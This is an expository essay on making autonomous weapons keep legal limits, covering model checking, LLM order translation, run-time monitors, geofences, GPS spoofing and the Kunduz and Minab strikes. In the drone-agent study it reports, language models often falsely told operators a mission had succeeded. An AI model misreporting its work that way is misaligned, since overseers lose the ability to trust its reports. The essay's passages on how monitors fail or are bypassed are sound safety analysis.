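In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, the philosopher Lucas (2013), then at the Naval Postgraduate School, writes, "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical." He wants machines that are safe and reliable and whose programs conform to the law and the rules of engagement. He argues that because machines have no beliefs or intentions, only the people who build and use them can commit war crimes, and he would prosecute those who skip or falsify the safety tests.

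Lucas turns Arkin's hope into a standard, under which a machine may work beside people or replace them if it has been shown to comply with the law at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances. Testers must first measure human performance and set a numerical benchmark. If a machine would both comply better than people and reduce the risk to troops, Lucas considers its use a moral duty.

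Measuring the ethical governor against human crews is a much clearer goal than giving a machine a conscience, and it would improve the debate about the governor. Its rules can be judged as engineering without asking whether they amount to morality. A navy could already test how well machines distinguish fighters from civilians by having actors stage scenes and presenting the same scenes to crews and machines. I can't see how it could run such a trial for proportionality, because experienced officers disagree about the right answer and so provide no standard for scoring the results.

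It may also not be enough for robots to behave as ethically as human soldiers. In a survey by Arkin's project of roboticists, soldiers, policymakers and the public, 66 per cent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked technology, so the sample was unlikely to be hostile to robots.

Lucas adds that nobody may leave the decision to attack to a machine without human oversight. A vehicle that has lost its link could therefore pass the test and still not be allowed to choose its own targets, unless decisions a commander made before launch count as oversight.

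## Proving that a mission keeps its limits

A commander's decisions before launch can count as oversight only if they still hold in situations nobody rehearsed. Testing the pirate mission path by path could not show this, because there were too many paths and the test ignored what changed between rounds. Model checking automatically searches every state that a model of a system can reach. Even a model with endless paths may have only a few thousand states, which a computer can search in moments. The search needs an exact statement of what must hold. Ordinary logic describes only a single moment, so it can't express a rule such as "no shot after the commander withdraws approval".

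### Always, eventually, until

Temporal logic is a notation for what must happen always, never or eventually. Its most common form, linear temporal logic, treats a mission as an endless row of moments, at each of which some simple statements are true and the others false. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, use these operators among others, where φ and ψ stand for any statements:

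| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □φ | φ holds now and at every later moment |
| ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later moment |
| ○φ | φ holds at the next moment |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds until then |

"Never" is □¬, so if z means that the vehicle is in a forbidden zone, the area limit is □¬z.

Suppose a drone may release its weapon only inside its assigned area, before a deadline, and after an approval that nobody has withdrawn. Let r mean that the drone releases the weapon at this moment, a that it is inside the area, d that the deadline has not passed, g that an approval arrives, and w that a withdrawal arrives. The approval lies in the past, so the rule also needs the operator S, for "since". φ S ψ means that ψ held at some moment up to now and φ has held at every moment after it. The rule is then

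□(r → a ∧ d ∧ (¬w S (g ∧ ¬w)))

In words, whenever the drone releases its weapon, it is inside the area, the deadline has not passed, and an approval has arrived with no withdrawal at the same time or since. The second ¬w means that if an approval and a withdrawal arrive at once, the withdrawal prevails.

An officer would more likely write "Do not fire until you have approval." The literal translation is ¬r W g, where W is a weaker "until" that doesn't require the approval ever to come. This formula forbids shots before the first approval and permits every shot after it, even if the commander has changed their mind.

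### How a checker finds the missing withdrawal

A programmer working from the officer's sentence might write drone software that stores one value, m, which changes from 0 to 1 when an approval arrives. The software may release the weapon if the drone is inside the area, the deadline has not passed and m is 1. It has no instruction for what to do if the approval is withdrawn.

The model must also record what the commander wants, so let s be 1 if the latest message from the commander was an approval and 0 otherwise. A state consists of the drone's position (inside or outside), the time (before or after the deadline), m and s. The checker starts with the drone outside, before the deadline, with m and s at 0. It then applies every event that could come next and lists each new state:

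1. One event leads to three new states. The drone may have entered the area, the commander may have approved, or the deadline may have passed.
2. A second event adds four more states. In one of them, the drone is inside the area before the deadline with m and s both at 1, so it may fire.
3. A third event adds another three states. In one of them, the drone is inside the area before the deadline, but m is 1 and s is 0 because the commander has withdrawn the approval.
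4. In that last state the software would release the weapon, which the rule forbids. The checker stops and prints the events that led there: enter, approve, withdraw, release.

The checker tries all shorter runs before longer ones, so the first run it finds that breaks the rule is one of the shortest, and a person can read it quickly.

The programmer now adds an instruction that sets m back to 0 when approval is withdrawn. With this change, m always equals s and the model can reach only eight states. The software can fire in only one of them, where the rule allows it. The checker visits all eight and finds no violation. This proves that the rule holds in the model for any number and order of approvals and withdrawals, even if the mission never ends.

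The same method suits the pirate mission. If a model included the chart's 49 steps, whether an approval is in force, ten fuel levels and zero to four missiles, it would have at most 49 × 2 × 10 × 5 = 4,900 states. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles this maximum, so the model can't include everything.

The check can also pass faulty software if the rule is wrong. If the officer's sentence serves as the rule, the checker will pass the first version of the software, because that version never fires before the first approval. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe such a mistake in their own work on a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night. They gave having the lights on a value of −1, because it used electricity, and the residents' safety a value of 10. The home followed a principle that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to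 a good one. The residents needed the lights to find their way out, but the lights counted as a bad consequence, so the home would not evacuate them.

Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have approved those values without noticing the problem. They propose also checking particular scenarios, for instance that the home always evacuates in a fire. For the drone, a planner could separately check that no shot ever follows a withdrawal without a new approval.

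### An aircraft that picks the least bad plan

Dennis and Fisher had already worked with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster on an unmanned aircraft that chooses between bad options. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* models the program that makes the aircraft's decisions. In normal flight, the aircraft follows plans that the researchers assume to be ethical. If none of these works, it requests new ones from a route planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the aircraft compares the plans by their most serious violations first.

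When the aircraft runs low on fuel, for example, it can land in a field with people, in a field with power lines, or on an empty public road. Hitting people is the worst outcome, so it rejects the first field. The power lines and the road both count as critical infrastructure, but in the second field the aircraft might also hit objects on the ground, so it chooses the road.

The researchers ran the model checker on another scenario, in which an intruder flies straight at the aircraft. The aircraft turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, a return to base and an emergency landing. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail. The researchers proved four properties, one for each concern. The third is

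□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

where B means "the aircraft believes", φ₃ is "do not collide with objects on the ground" and φ₄ is "do not collide with aircraft". At every moment, if the aircraft believes that its chosen plan might violate φ₃, it also believes that each untried alternative might violate φ₃ or φ₄. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

Larger checks take far longer. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the group reported that verifying four properties of an unmanned aircraft took four days, which is too long to repeat the check in flight whenever the situation changes.

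*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the aircraft chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". According to Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, the researchers tried every combination of violated concerns, varied which plans were available, and varied which plans succeeded. By varying the available plans, they confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if it had no empty field to land in.

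The proofs rest on the strong assumptions that the aircraft is civilian, that it is always in exactly one phase of flight, and that its designers know all the phases in advance. They also treat a plan as either violating a concern or not, so clipping a runway light counts the same as destroying a hangar. The researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario, including the labels. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports the same shortcut throughout the field. The case studies it surveys, including Arkin's governor, either gathered evidence by very simple means or had an "oracle" supply it.

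The first paper also contains a mistake of the kind model checking can find. In a scenario the researchers did not check, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a crewed aircraft. In the text, hitting the crewed aircraft is ranked as the worst outcome, and the aircraft turns left. But the printed code reverses the ranks, so the same selection rule would send the aircraft straight on. Under the fourth property, the aircraft risks hitting another aircraft only if every alternative carries that risk too. The code would have failed a check of this property, because turning left carries no such risk.

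Dennis and colleagues let the aircraft violate a concern if every other option is worse, which makes sense because an aircraft has to come down somewhere. But a weapon can nearly always be left unfired, so the limits on firing can be absolute. This avoids the risk of ranking them wrongly.

### Orders in ordinary language

Few officers can write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate orders into it. A model can produce a formula that doesn't match the order, or it can interpret the order correctly but make an error while flying the mission. These two kinds of error need different remedies.

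Schön and colleagues at ETH Zürich measured only translation accuracy, using a program to test whether each translated English instruction was logically equivalent to a known correct formula. One set of instructions was for a robot that visits places, carries objects and takes photographs. Another combined colour names into deeply nested sentences with structures absent from the training data. A third was for a rover in a mine, which might have to collect explosives, set them off at a particular vein, be clear of the danger area within a minute, and drive out.

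| Translator | Errand robot, 678 instructions | Nested sentences, 1,992 | Mine rover, 599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (data centre) | 9.0% wrong | 26.0% wrong | 2.8% wrong |
| GPT-6 Astra (data centre) | 11.5% | 26.7% | 3.8% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator (on board) | 20.0% | 33.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained for the task (on board) | 19.9% | 47.8% | 16.4% |

A vehicle that has lost its link can't reach a data centre, so the researchers built a small translator that doesn't generate text. For the robot and the rover, it answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether there is a place the vehicle must never enter, and assembles the formula from the answers. This takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. Every formula it produces is well formed, so a syntax check can't catch its mistakes.

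Even the best result is poor for an armed vehicle. If 2.8 per cent of translations are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong formula in 20 orders is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43 per cent. Real orders could be harder to translate, because a language model rather than a human operator phrased the rover's commands. The rule about withdrawn approvals is also nested, although less deeply than many sentences about colours.

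The officer can catch a wrong formula without reading it, by checking sample runs that it allows. In *As You Wish* (2026), a study of mission planning for farm robots, software generates these runs and an arbiter compares them with the original request. An officer who saw the run "approve, withdraw, release" would object, because the release comes after approval has been withdrawn. The study also tests vague wording, such as a "low" temperature instead of one below 30 °C, where somebody has to choose the number.

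Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, work with a version of the logic that handles distances and times. "Stay at least 500 metres from the clinic for the next ten minutes" becomes

□[0, 600] (distance − 500 ≥ 0)

with the time in seconds. The formula also yields a margin, the smallest value of distance − 500 during the flight. If the drone's distances are 900, 620, 540 and 700 metres, the margin is 40 metres, which is too little for a drone that may be 50 metres from where it thinks it is.

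Their system, which they tested in simulation and on real drones, also repairs orders. If no route satisfies the formula, the planning software identifies the conflicting parts, and a language model decides whether to relax a time bound or some other requirement, but it may never relax a safety constraint such as a no-fly zone. A limit in a military order would therefore be protected only if someone had marked it as a safety constraint. "Do not fire after 06:00" looks like an ordinary time bound, and a repair program that treats it as one could move it to 06:20.

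### Models at the controls

In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) tested language models that fly the mission themselves. They connected the models to two widely used autopilots through a server with 98 commands, such as "take off". In the main experiment, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each flew eight simulated missions five times on each autopilot. Smaller experiments and 27 flights of real quadcopters in netted cages brought the total to 1,037 scored flights. The researchers judged each flight from its records and ignored the model's own account.

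The models failed in 124 flights, or 12 per cent. Some failures came from server defects. But the researchers repeated some failed flights after repairs and replaced none that had passed, so 12 per cent is probably too low. In 62 of the 124 failures, the model reported success to the operator. One such report showed "MISSION COMPLETE" next to the vehicle's position, which was 1,209 metres from the launch point.

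Many of these errors arose in carrying out the mission rather than in understanding the English. In the largest group, 20 flights, the server replied "success" when the autopilot accepted a movement command, so the model sent its next command before the drone had arrived. The models also timed holds poorly. One mission asked for a hold of about ten seconds, which a model can time only by making further calls to the server. The holds lasted between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, and only 26 of 110 came within two seconds of the target. A model may translate "hold for ten seconds" into a correct formula and still hold for the wrong length of time.

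The area limit held much better because it did not depend on the model. The server had a geofence, software that blocks any command to cross a mapped boundary. When told to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, the models declined in 48 of 110 flights. In the other 62 they issued the command, and the server blocked it every time. With similar server software that had no geofence, drones left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 flights.

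A simple script without a language model passed all eight of its missions on the first autopilot, and all 40 of its runs on the second once the researchers had repaired the server. Models supervising a longer survey passed only three of nine. If people know the task in advance, it makes more sense for a language model to help draft the order, an officer to check it, and conventional software to fly the mission. The models were worth using only where the plan needed outside information. In one mission they had to look up the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and come back, and they succeeded in 37 of 51 flights.

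### From the model to the vehicle

The proof about the drone's approval assumed that every withdrawal reaches the drone. Suppose the model also allows for jamming, so that the commander can withdraw the approval and set s to 0 while m stays at 1. The repaired software fails in the same four events as the original. No onboard software could prevent this, because the drone can't respond to a message that never arrived. The designers would have to change the mission order, for example by making each approval expire after a few minutes.

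A model may also differ from the software it describes. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, distinguish checking a model from checking every execution of the actual program. Their tools do the latter for Java programs, so they catch mistakes programmers make when turning a correct design into code.

Neither method covers the sensors or the machinery. Dennis's slides illustrate this with a robot given the instruction "if you believe there is an obstacle then stop". The checker tries every combination of beliefs about obstacles and paths, and proves that the robot will try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The robot could still mistake a glass door for open space, or its brakes could fail.

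The proof reduces the problem to a few quantities that engineers can measure. If the software releases the weapon only when it believes a, d and the approval to be true, a release can break the rule only if one of those beliefs is wrong. Suppose that, at the moment of release, the drone's belief about its position is wrong in 1 case in 100, its belief about the time in 1 in 10,000, and its belief about the approval in 1 in 1,000. The chance that the release breaks the rule is then at most 0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.001, or about 1.1 per cent. Position errors account for almost all of that, so better navigation would help far more than a second proof. Dennis and colleagues used a probabilistic model checker to do a related calculation for a robot that tries to keep a person from falling into a hole.

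### What ASIMOV has published

Such error rates would have to come from tests. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has a programme to develop tests for the ethical side of autonomy, called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. According to DARPA's page on the programme, *ASIMOV*, it aims to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a system is to deal with it, and it will not build autonomous systems. Contractors are to build software that generates many variations of a scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty. DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles and standards that guide military personnel in operations, and it gives particular weight to following the commander's intent.

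DARPA's call for proposals asked for benchmarks, evaluation methods and a prototype evaluation system. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes a contract shared with the University of New South Wales. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, reports on another contractor and says the programme lasts 24 months, so it should end around the end of 2026.

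ASIMOV has so far published its measurement goals, but these announcements contain no benchmarks, scores or test results, and the programme's page had none in January 2026 either.

A benchmark could test the assumptions behind a proof, such as that a drone can recognise a clinic. But a score is an average over the chosen scenarios, so a system that scores 99 per cent could still have a fault that appears in every mission near a border. A benchmark also needs agreed answers to score against, and there are none for proportionality.

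### Monitors during the mission

A run-time check applies the rule to the mission as it actually unfolds. It therefore also works when the software differs from the model or when something happens that nobody modelled. The rule about approvals is cheap to monitor because the monitor has to remember only one yes-or-no value, v, which says whether an approval is in force. At each moment it computes

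v = ¬w ∧ (g ∨ v′)

where v′ is the value from the moment before. An approval sets v to true, a withdrawal sets it to false, and otherwise it stays as it was. The monitor blocks a release unless a, d and v are all true, whatever software asked for it.

Aviation engineers call this pattern run-time assurance. A simple monitor, which they can test thoroughly, limits a complicated system that they can't. The server in Ramos Silva and Burke's experiments works this way, and its checks typically delayed a command by 0.12 milliseconds. The monitor needs checking too. While testing theirs, the researchers found and fixed a fault in the altitude check that could have hidden a breach of the geofence. The geofence is also only horizontal, and a command from any other program connected to the drone bypasses it.

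*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) applies monitors with past-time operators, such as "since", to language models that assist military staffs. Separate monitors check different aspects of a policy, and the system combines their results into one decision. For each blocked action, the system records the clause responsible, giving investigators more information than the single reply "constraint" in the Naval Postgraduate School's charts.

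Rules for a group of vehicles are harder to monitor. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) gives the example of rules of engagement that forbid a swarm to assemble a complete intelligence package on a protected site. Each drone might take only a few harmless pictures while the swarm as a whole breaks the rule. Shared ammunition limits have the same problem. If four drones may fire two missiles between them and lose contact with one another, each drone's monitor could allow it to fire two, for a total of eight. A planner can prevent this by assigning the two missiles to particular drones before launch, though this makes the swarm less flexible.

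Monitors also can't enforce every formula. A rule that something must never happen fails at a definite moment, so a monitor can block the action that would break it. A monitor can't enforce "the drone eventually returns" this way, because the drone might always still come back. The planner has to turn that rule into a deadline, such as "the drone returns within three hours", and even then the monitor can only raise the alarm or order the drone home while it still has enough fuel.

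A monitor may also miss the same errors as the system it checks. Ramos Silva and Burke state that their results assume correct telemetry, the data the drone sends about its position and condition. If the autopilot and the monitor rely on the same satellite receiver, false signals give both the wrong position, and the monitor will approve a release outside the area.

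## No-fly zones and assigned areas

In Ramos Silva and Burke's drone experiments, the geofence only had to compare a requested destination with a map. An aeroplane already flying towards a boundary is a harder case because it can't stop in the air, and it will cross the boundary unless it starts to turn before reaching it.

Hayhurst, a NASA engineer, lists the steps of a geofence in a set of slides: load the limits, navigate within them, identify a coming violation, and act to avoid it. The map typically stores each zone as a polygon, a list of corner points with a lowest and highest altitude. To test whether the vehicle is inside, software can draw a line from the vehicle's position in any direction and count how many of the polygon's sides it crosses. If the count is odd, the vehicle is inside. The software also projects the vehicle's path some seconds ahead and repeats the test there.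 If the projected path crosses the boundary, a multicopter can brake and hover, a boat can reverse its engines, and an aeroplane has to turn.

### How early an aeroplane has to turn

The worst case is an aeroplane flying straight at the line. It may be closer to the line than its estimated position, by an error e. At speed v, it flies a further v × t towards the line during the reaction time t, while the software computes a response and the wings roll into the turn. It also needs room for the turn itself.

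In a level turn with the wings banked at an angle φ, the vertical part of the lift L supports the weight, so L cos φ = mg. The horizontal part bends the path into a circle of radius r, so L sin φ = mv²/r. Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan φ = v²/(gr), or r = v²/(g tan φ). After a quarter of the circle, the aeroplane is one radius closer to the line and flying parallel to it. The margin is therefore

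d = e + vt + v²/(g tan φ)

With 30° of bank, one second of delay and 30 metres of position error, the margins are:

| Speed | Position error | Reaction | Turn | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 30 m | 25 m | 110 m | 165 m |
| 50 m/s | 30 m | 50 m | 441 m | 521 m |
| 100 m/s | 30 m | 100 m | 1,766 m | 1,896 m |

Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 metres a second makes the margin 3.6 times as large, because the turning radius grows with the square of the speed. A tailwind of 15 metres a second adds about 240 metres to the margin at 50 metres a second, because the wind carries the aeroplane towards the line throughout the turn and the aeroplane has to turn past 90 degrees to stop approaching it.

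A fixed margin like this uses up a lot of the assigned area. In a district ten kilometres on a side, a drone that stays 521 metres from every edge can use 80 of the 100 square kilometres. At twice the speed, it can use only 39. Software that takes the heading into account can use a smaller margin. If the drone approaches the boundary at an angle α, the margin in still air is e + vt sin α + r(1 − cos α). At 50 metres a second and 30 degrees, that is only 114 metres.

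For a slow multicopter, the largest part of the margin is the 30 metres of position error. At 15 metres per second, the aircraft travels 15 metres before it reacts and about 23 more while braking at 5 metres per second squared. A more accurate receiver would therefore reduce the margin more than stronger braking would.

### A geofence that can cut the power

These margins don't help if a faulty autopilot fails to keep the drone inside the fence. NASA's Safeguard is a separate unit designed for this case. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes how it enforces rules that people set before the flight, including zones to stay in, zones to stay out of, and limits on speed and height. The unit works independently of the autopilot and needs no radio link. When it predicts a violation, it first sends a warning so the autopilot can turn away. If that fails, a second signal can shut the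 drone down.

Safeguard is another example of run-time assurance. According to Hayhurst, its algorithms for detecting boundaries are formally verified, even for complicated polygons, and the unit doesn't rely solely on GPS.

In a test that NASA describes, a drone flew a search pattern and then headed straight for its objective. Safeguard shut it down, and it fell into a net. The researchers had adjusted the drone's speed for the wind so that they could estimate where it would land. A drone without power keeps moving forward as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone flying at 15 metres a second at a height of 100 metres would fall for 4.5 seconds and travel another 68 metres, so the shutdown line has to lie at least that far inside the real boundary.

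NASA developed Safeguard, which can cut a drone's power, for small and midsize civilian drones. Cutting an armed drone's power would drop fuel and munitions on whoever is below, so it would make more sense to disable the weapons first, then order the drone to turn back, and cut the power only if it keeps going.

### From a barrier to a warning

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, has the most experience with geofences and has largely stopped enforcing them. In its earlier system, the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned its user, and would not fly into them (Fortune, 2015). In January 2025, DJI announced that its apps in the United States would use maps from the Federal Aviation Administration and show the former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot receives an alert but can keep flying (DJI, 2025).

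DJI said the change followed similar ones in Europe and fitted the aims of the FAA's Remote ID rule, under which drones broadcast their identity and position. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* dates the first European changes to January 2024, in countries including Britain, Belgium, France and Germany. It adds that nobody knows whether US restrictions on DJI's products also influenced the US change.

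DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* (2025) stressed that the change makes the pilot fully responsible for violations. Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates* called the change significant but consistent with the principle that the operator is ultimately responsible. After critical comments online, DJI replied that the system, introduced in 2013 when there were few rules for drones, had always been a voluntary educational tool. However, the software had blocked drones from entering some zones, which does not fit that description well.

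A geofence that only warns the pilot may be reasonable for a hobby drone with its owner nearby, but it has no effect on an armed vehicle that has lost its link, because the warning reaches nobody. DJI's decision also shows that a supplier can change a geofence from blocking entry to only warning with a software update. A commander who relies on an area limit therefore needs to know which software version is on board and whether it blocks entry or only warns.

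### A missile that searches an assigned area

An area limit can also restrict where a weapon searches for targets. Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile with a radar in its nose. An aircraft can launch it at targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight, in what CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls the missile's indirect mode. The missile then searches a programmed "kill box" and attacks vehicles it recognises there.

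*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a squadron's weapons leader, lists the missile's settings: the target's position, the points where the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself, and the attack mode. In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area. In an area attack, up to twelve missiles each search a different part. In a column attack, each missile counts along a line of vehicles and hits the one with its assigned number.

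The start point protects whatever lies between the aircraft and the box. If friendly tanks are 3 kilometres from the aircraft and enemy tanks are 8 kilometres away, a missile that starts searching at 7 kilometres passes over the friendly tanks without looking for targets. Army Technology, a trade publication, presents this delayed search as a way to limit unintended damage. The stop and self-destruct points also protect whatever lies beyond the box.

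The area setting doesn't protect anyone inside the box, including friendly tank crews that took a wrong turn, enemy crews trying to surrender, people standing next to a tank, and civilians in vehicles that the radar mistakes for armour. The box also stays fixed while targets move. A column travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 300 metres in half a minute, and other vehicles may have taken its place by the time the missile arrives. The person who draws the box therefore has to be sure that anything in it that looks like a tank at that moment will be a legitimate target.

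Mulholland reports that 21 of 22 missiles hit in the air force's 2005 trials, against both stationary and moving targets. With so few firings, the true hit rate could plausibly be as low as 77 per cent. More importantly, a hit rate doesn't show how often the missile would choose the wrong vehicle in a box that also contains buses and lorries.

*Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, a 2005 paper about missile seekers in general by Britton, Manchanda and Salmond of the British defence company QinetiQ, predicted that rules of engagement would require a missile to hit "the nominated target" instead of any valid one. It proposes sending the missile a list of the objects around the target, with their positions and sizes, including things it must avoid. On arrival, the missile makes its own list, matches the two, and calculates a level of confidence that it has found the right object.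 The rules of engagement could then set a minimum confidence. But if the target is moving, the missile needs a fresh list shortly before it arrives, and therefore a working data link.

As a simpler solution, Brimstone's makers added laser guidance so that somebody can mark the individual vehicle to hit, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. The area setting remains useful when nobody can see the target, but that is also when there is most doubt about what is in the area.

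### Jamming and false satellite signals

Geofences and search boxes both depend on the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which is usually based on signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. These signals are so weak on arrival that a nearby transmitter of a few watts can drown them out, which is called jamming. Jamming can at least be detected, because the receiver stops producing a position, and the order can specify what the vehicle should do then.

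False signals, known as spoofing, are more dangerous because the receiver still reports a position, but the wrong one. Suppose an enemy makes the 50 m/s aeroplane appear 600 metres further from a forbidden zone than it is. When the software calculates that the boundary is 521 metres ahead, the aeroplane is already 79 metres inside the zone. It needs another 491 metres to react and turn, so it flies 570 metres into the zone without recording a violation.

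In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite navigation signals to make a hovering drone helicopter sink towards the ground, because its receiver indicated that it was climbing. Crewed vehicles are vulnerable too. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, and maritime analysts blamed interference with satellite navigation.

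Inertial navigation offers some protection, since it needs no outside signal. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the vehicle's movements, and software adds these up from a known starting point, along with any measurement errors. If an accelerometer has a constant error b, the position is wrong by about ½bt² after a time t, for at least the first several minutes. An error of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by about 20 metres after 200 seconds and 180 metres after ten minutes.

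The radar-hunting drone from the opening example had to hold fire and go home if its position might be wrong by more than 50 metres. If the error is 30 metres when the jamming begins, it reaches that limit after 200 seconds. Until then, the geofence's margin should widen as the error grows. After that, the drone still has to fly home with poor navigation, so the planner needs to leave a wide corridor.

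An inertial unit can also reveal false satellite signals. If the satellite position moves away from the inertial position faster than normal drift, the software can stop using the satellites. An enemy who shifts the satellite position slowly enough may still escape notice. Many navigation systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial unit during flight, so false signals gradually corrupt the inertial position too.

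To remove the drift, the vehicle has to recognise something outside itself. A camera can match the ground with stored pictures, a radar altimeter can match the height of the terrain with a map, and a submarine can use sonar to do the same with the seabed. Star trackers work above the clouds. Picture matching fails over open sea, fresh snow or a town that has changed since it was photographed, and terrain matching fails over flat land. A planner can partly allow for this by drawing the boundary along a river or a coast, which the camera can recognise without coordinates. A time limit also helps, because an enemy cannot extend the flight by falsifying the vehicle's position.

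### A hospital on the list

A vehicle with perfect navigation can still attack a protected place if nobody consults the list of such places. This happened in the Afghan city of Kunduz on 3 October 2015, when a crewed US AC-130U gunship fired 211 rounds at a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, also known as Doctors Without Borders). United States Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counts 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the death toll to 42.

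The hospital had been in US military databases as a protected site for a year, and MSF had sent its coordinates to several headquarters again that week. But the crew took off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing material, and a communications system then failed on the way. The investigation describes how the mistake developed:

1. A threat from the ground made the crew take defensive measures, which reduced the accuracy with which it could locate targets.
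2. The controller with the US ground troops sent the coordinates of a government compound that the Taliban held. On the aircraft, they pointed to an empty field.
3. The crew looked for a compound nearby and found the hospital, about 300 metres away. It asked whether this was the target. Fifteen seconds later the controller said yes, although nobody on the ground could see it.
4. The aircraft moved directly over the city, where its sensors were more accurate. A crew member entered the coordinates again and found another compound, about 400 metres from the hospital. This was the real target.
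5. The crew asked for a description. The controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which fitted the hospital well enough, so the crew went back to it.

The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes in all and never compared its position with the no-strike list. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the list had the right location but that the crew "did not have ready access" to it. It adds that the hospital had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

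An automatic check would probably have prevented this attack. If the aircraft had carried the list, software could have blocked fire at any point within 200 metres of a protected site. The two compounds were 400 metres apart, so the software would have blocked fire on the hospital and allowed it on the real target, as long as the crew could locate what it was aiming at to within 200 metres. The check would not have required any judgement about gates or about who was in the building.

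The military adopted part of this remedy. CENTCOM (2016) announced that US forces had verified the coordinates of MSF's sites and similar facilities in Afghanistan. It also said that aircraft systems now carried the no-strike database from take-off, so that crews would depend less on messages sent during flight. The announcement does not mention software that would block a shot at a listed site, so a crew could presumably still fire without checking the database.

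Hospital staff and the United Nations began alerting US commands eleven minutes after the first shot, and the firing stopped after half an hour. Commanders could not make even that late a correction if the vehicle were out of contact.

### A school inside the target

Preloading the list helps only if it is accurate. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

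The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Crust News, which is openly hostile to the US government, relays a preliminary finding first reported by the New York Times. According to that finding, US Central Command had taken the coordinates from an intelligence database that still listed the school as part of the compound, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the same preliminary finding as evidence that the US failed to take all feasible precautions.

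In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were demanding the Pentagon's investigation, which was still unpublished in mid-October. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that investigators attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. These accounts agree that the record was outdated, but how much AI contributed will remain unclear until the full report is public.

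In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the possibility that missiles aimed at the compound had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The US State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

If the missiles in Minab hit the building they were aimed at, neither better navigation nor a geofence drawn from the same database would have saved the school. The target data itself was wrong, so copying it onto every aircraft would have copied the error too. In Kunduz, by contrast, the correct information existed but was not on the aircraft.

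Newer information was available. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 1 December 2025, three months before the attack, that shows the wall and people in front of the school. Sgourdou (2026), in *CNN*, summarises an American news report that military personnel had also ignored warnings about old database entries.

A large campaign makes even rare errors likely. If one target record in 1,000 is wrong in this way and a force attacks 1,000 sites, the chance that at least one attack relies on a wrong record is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

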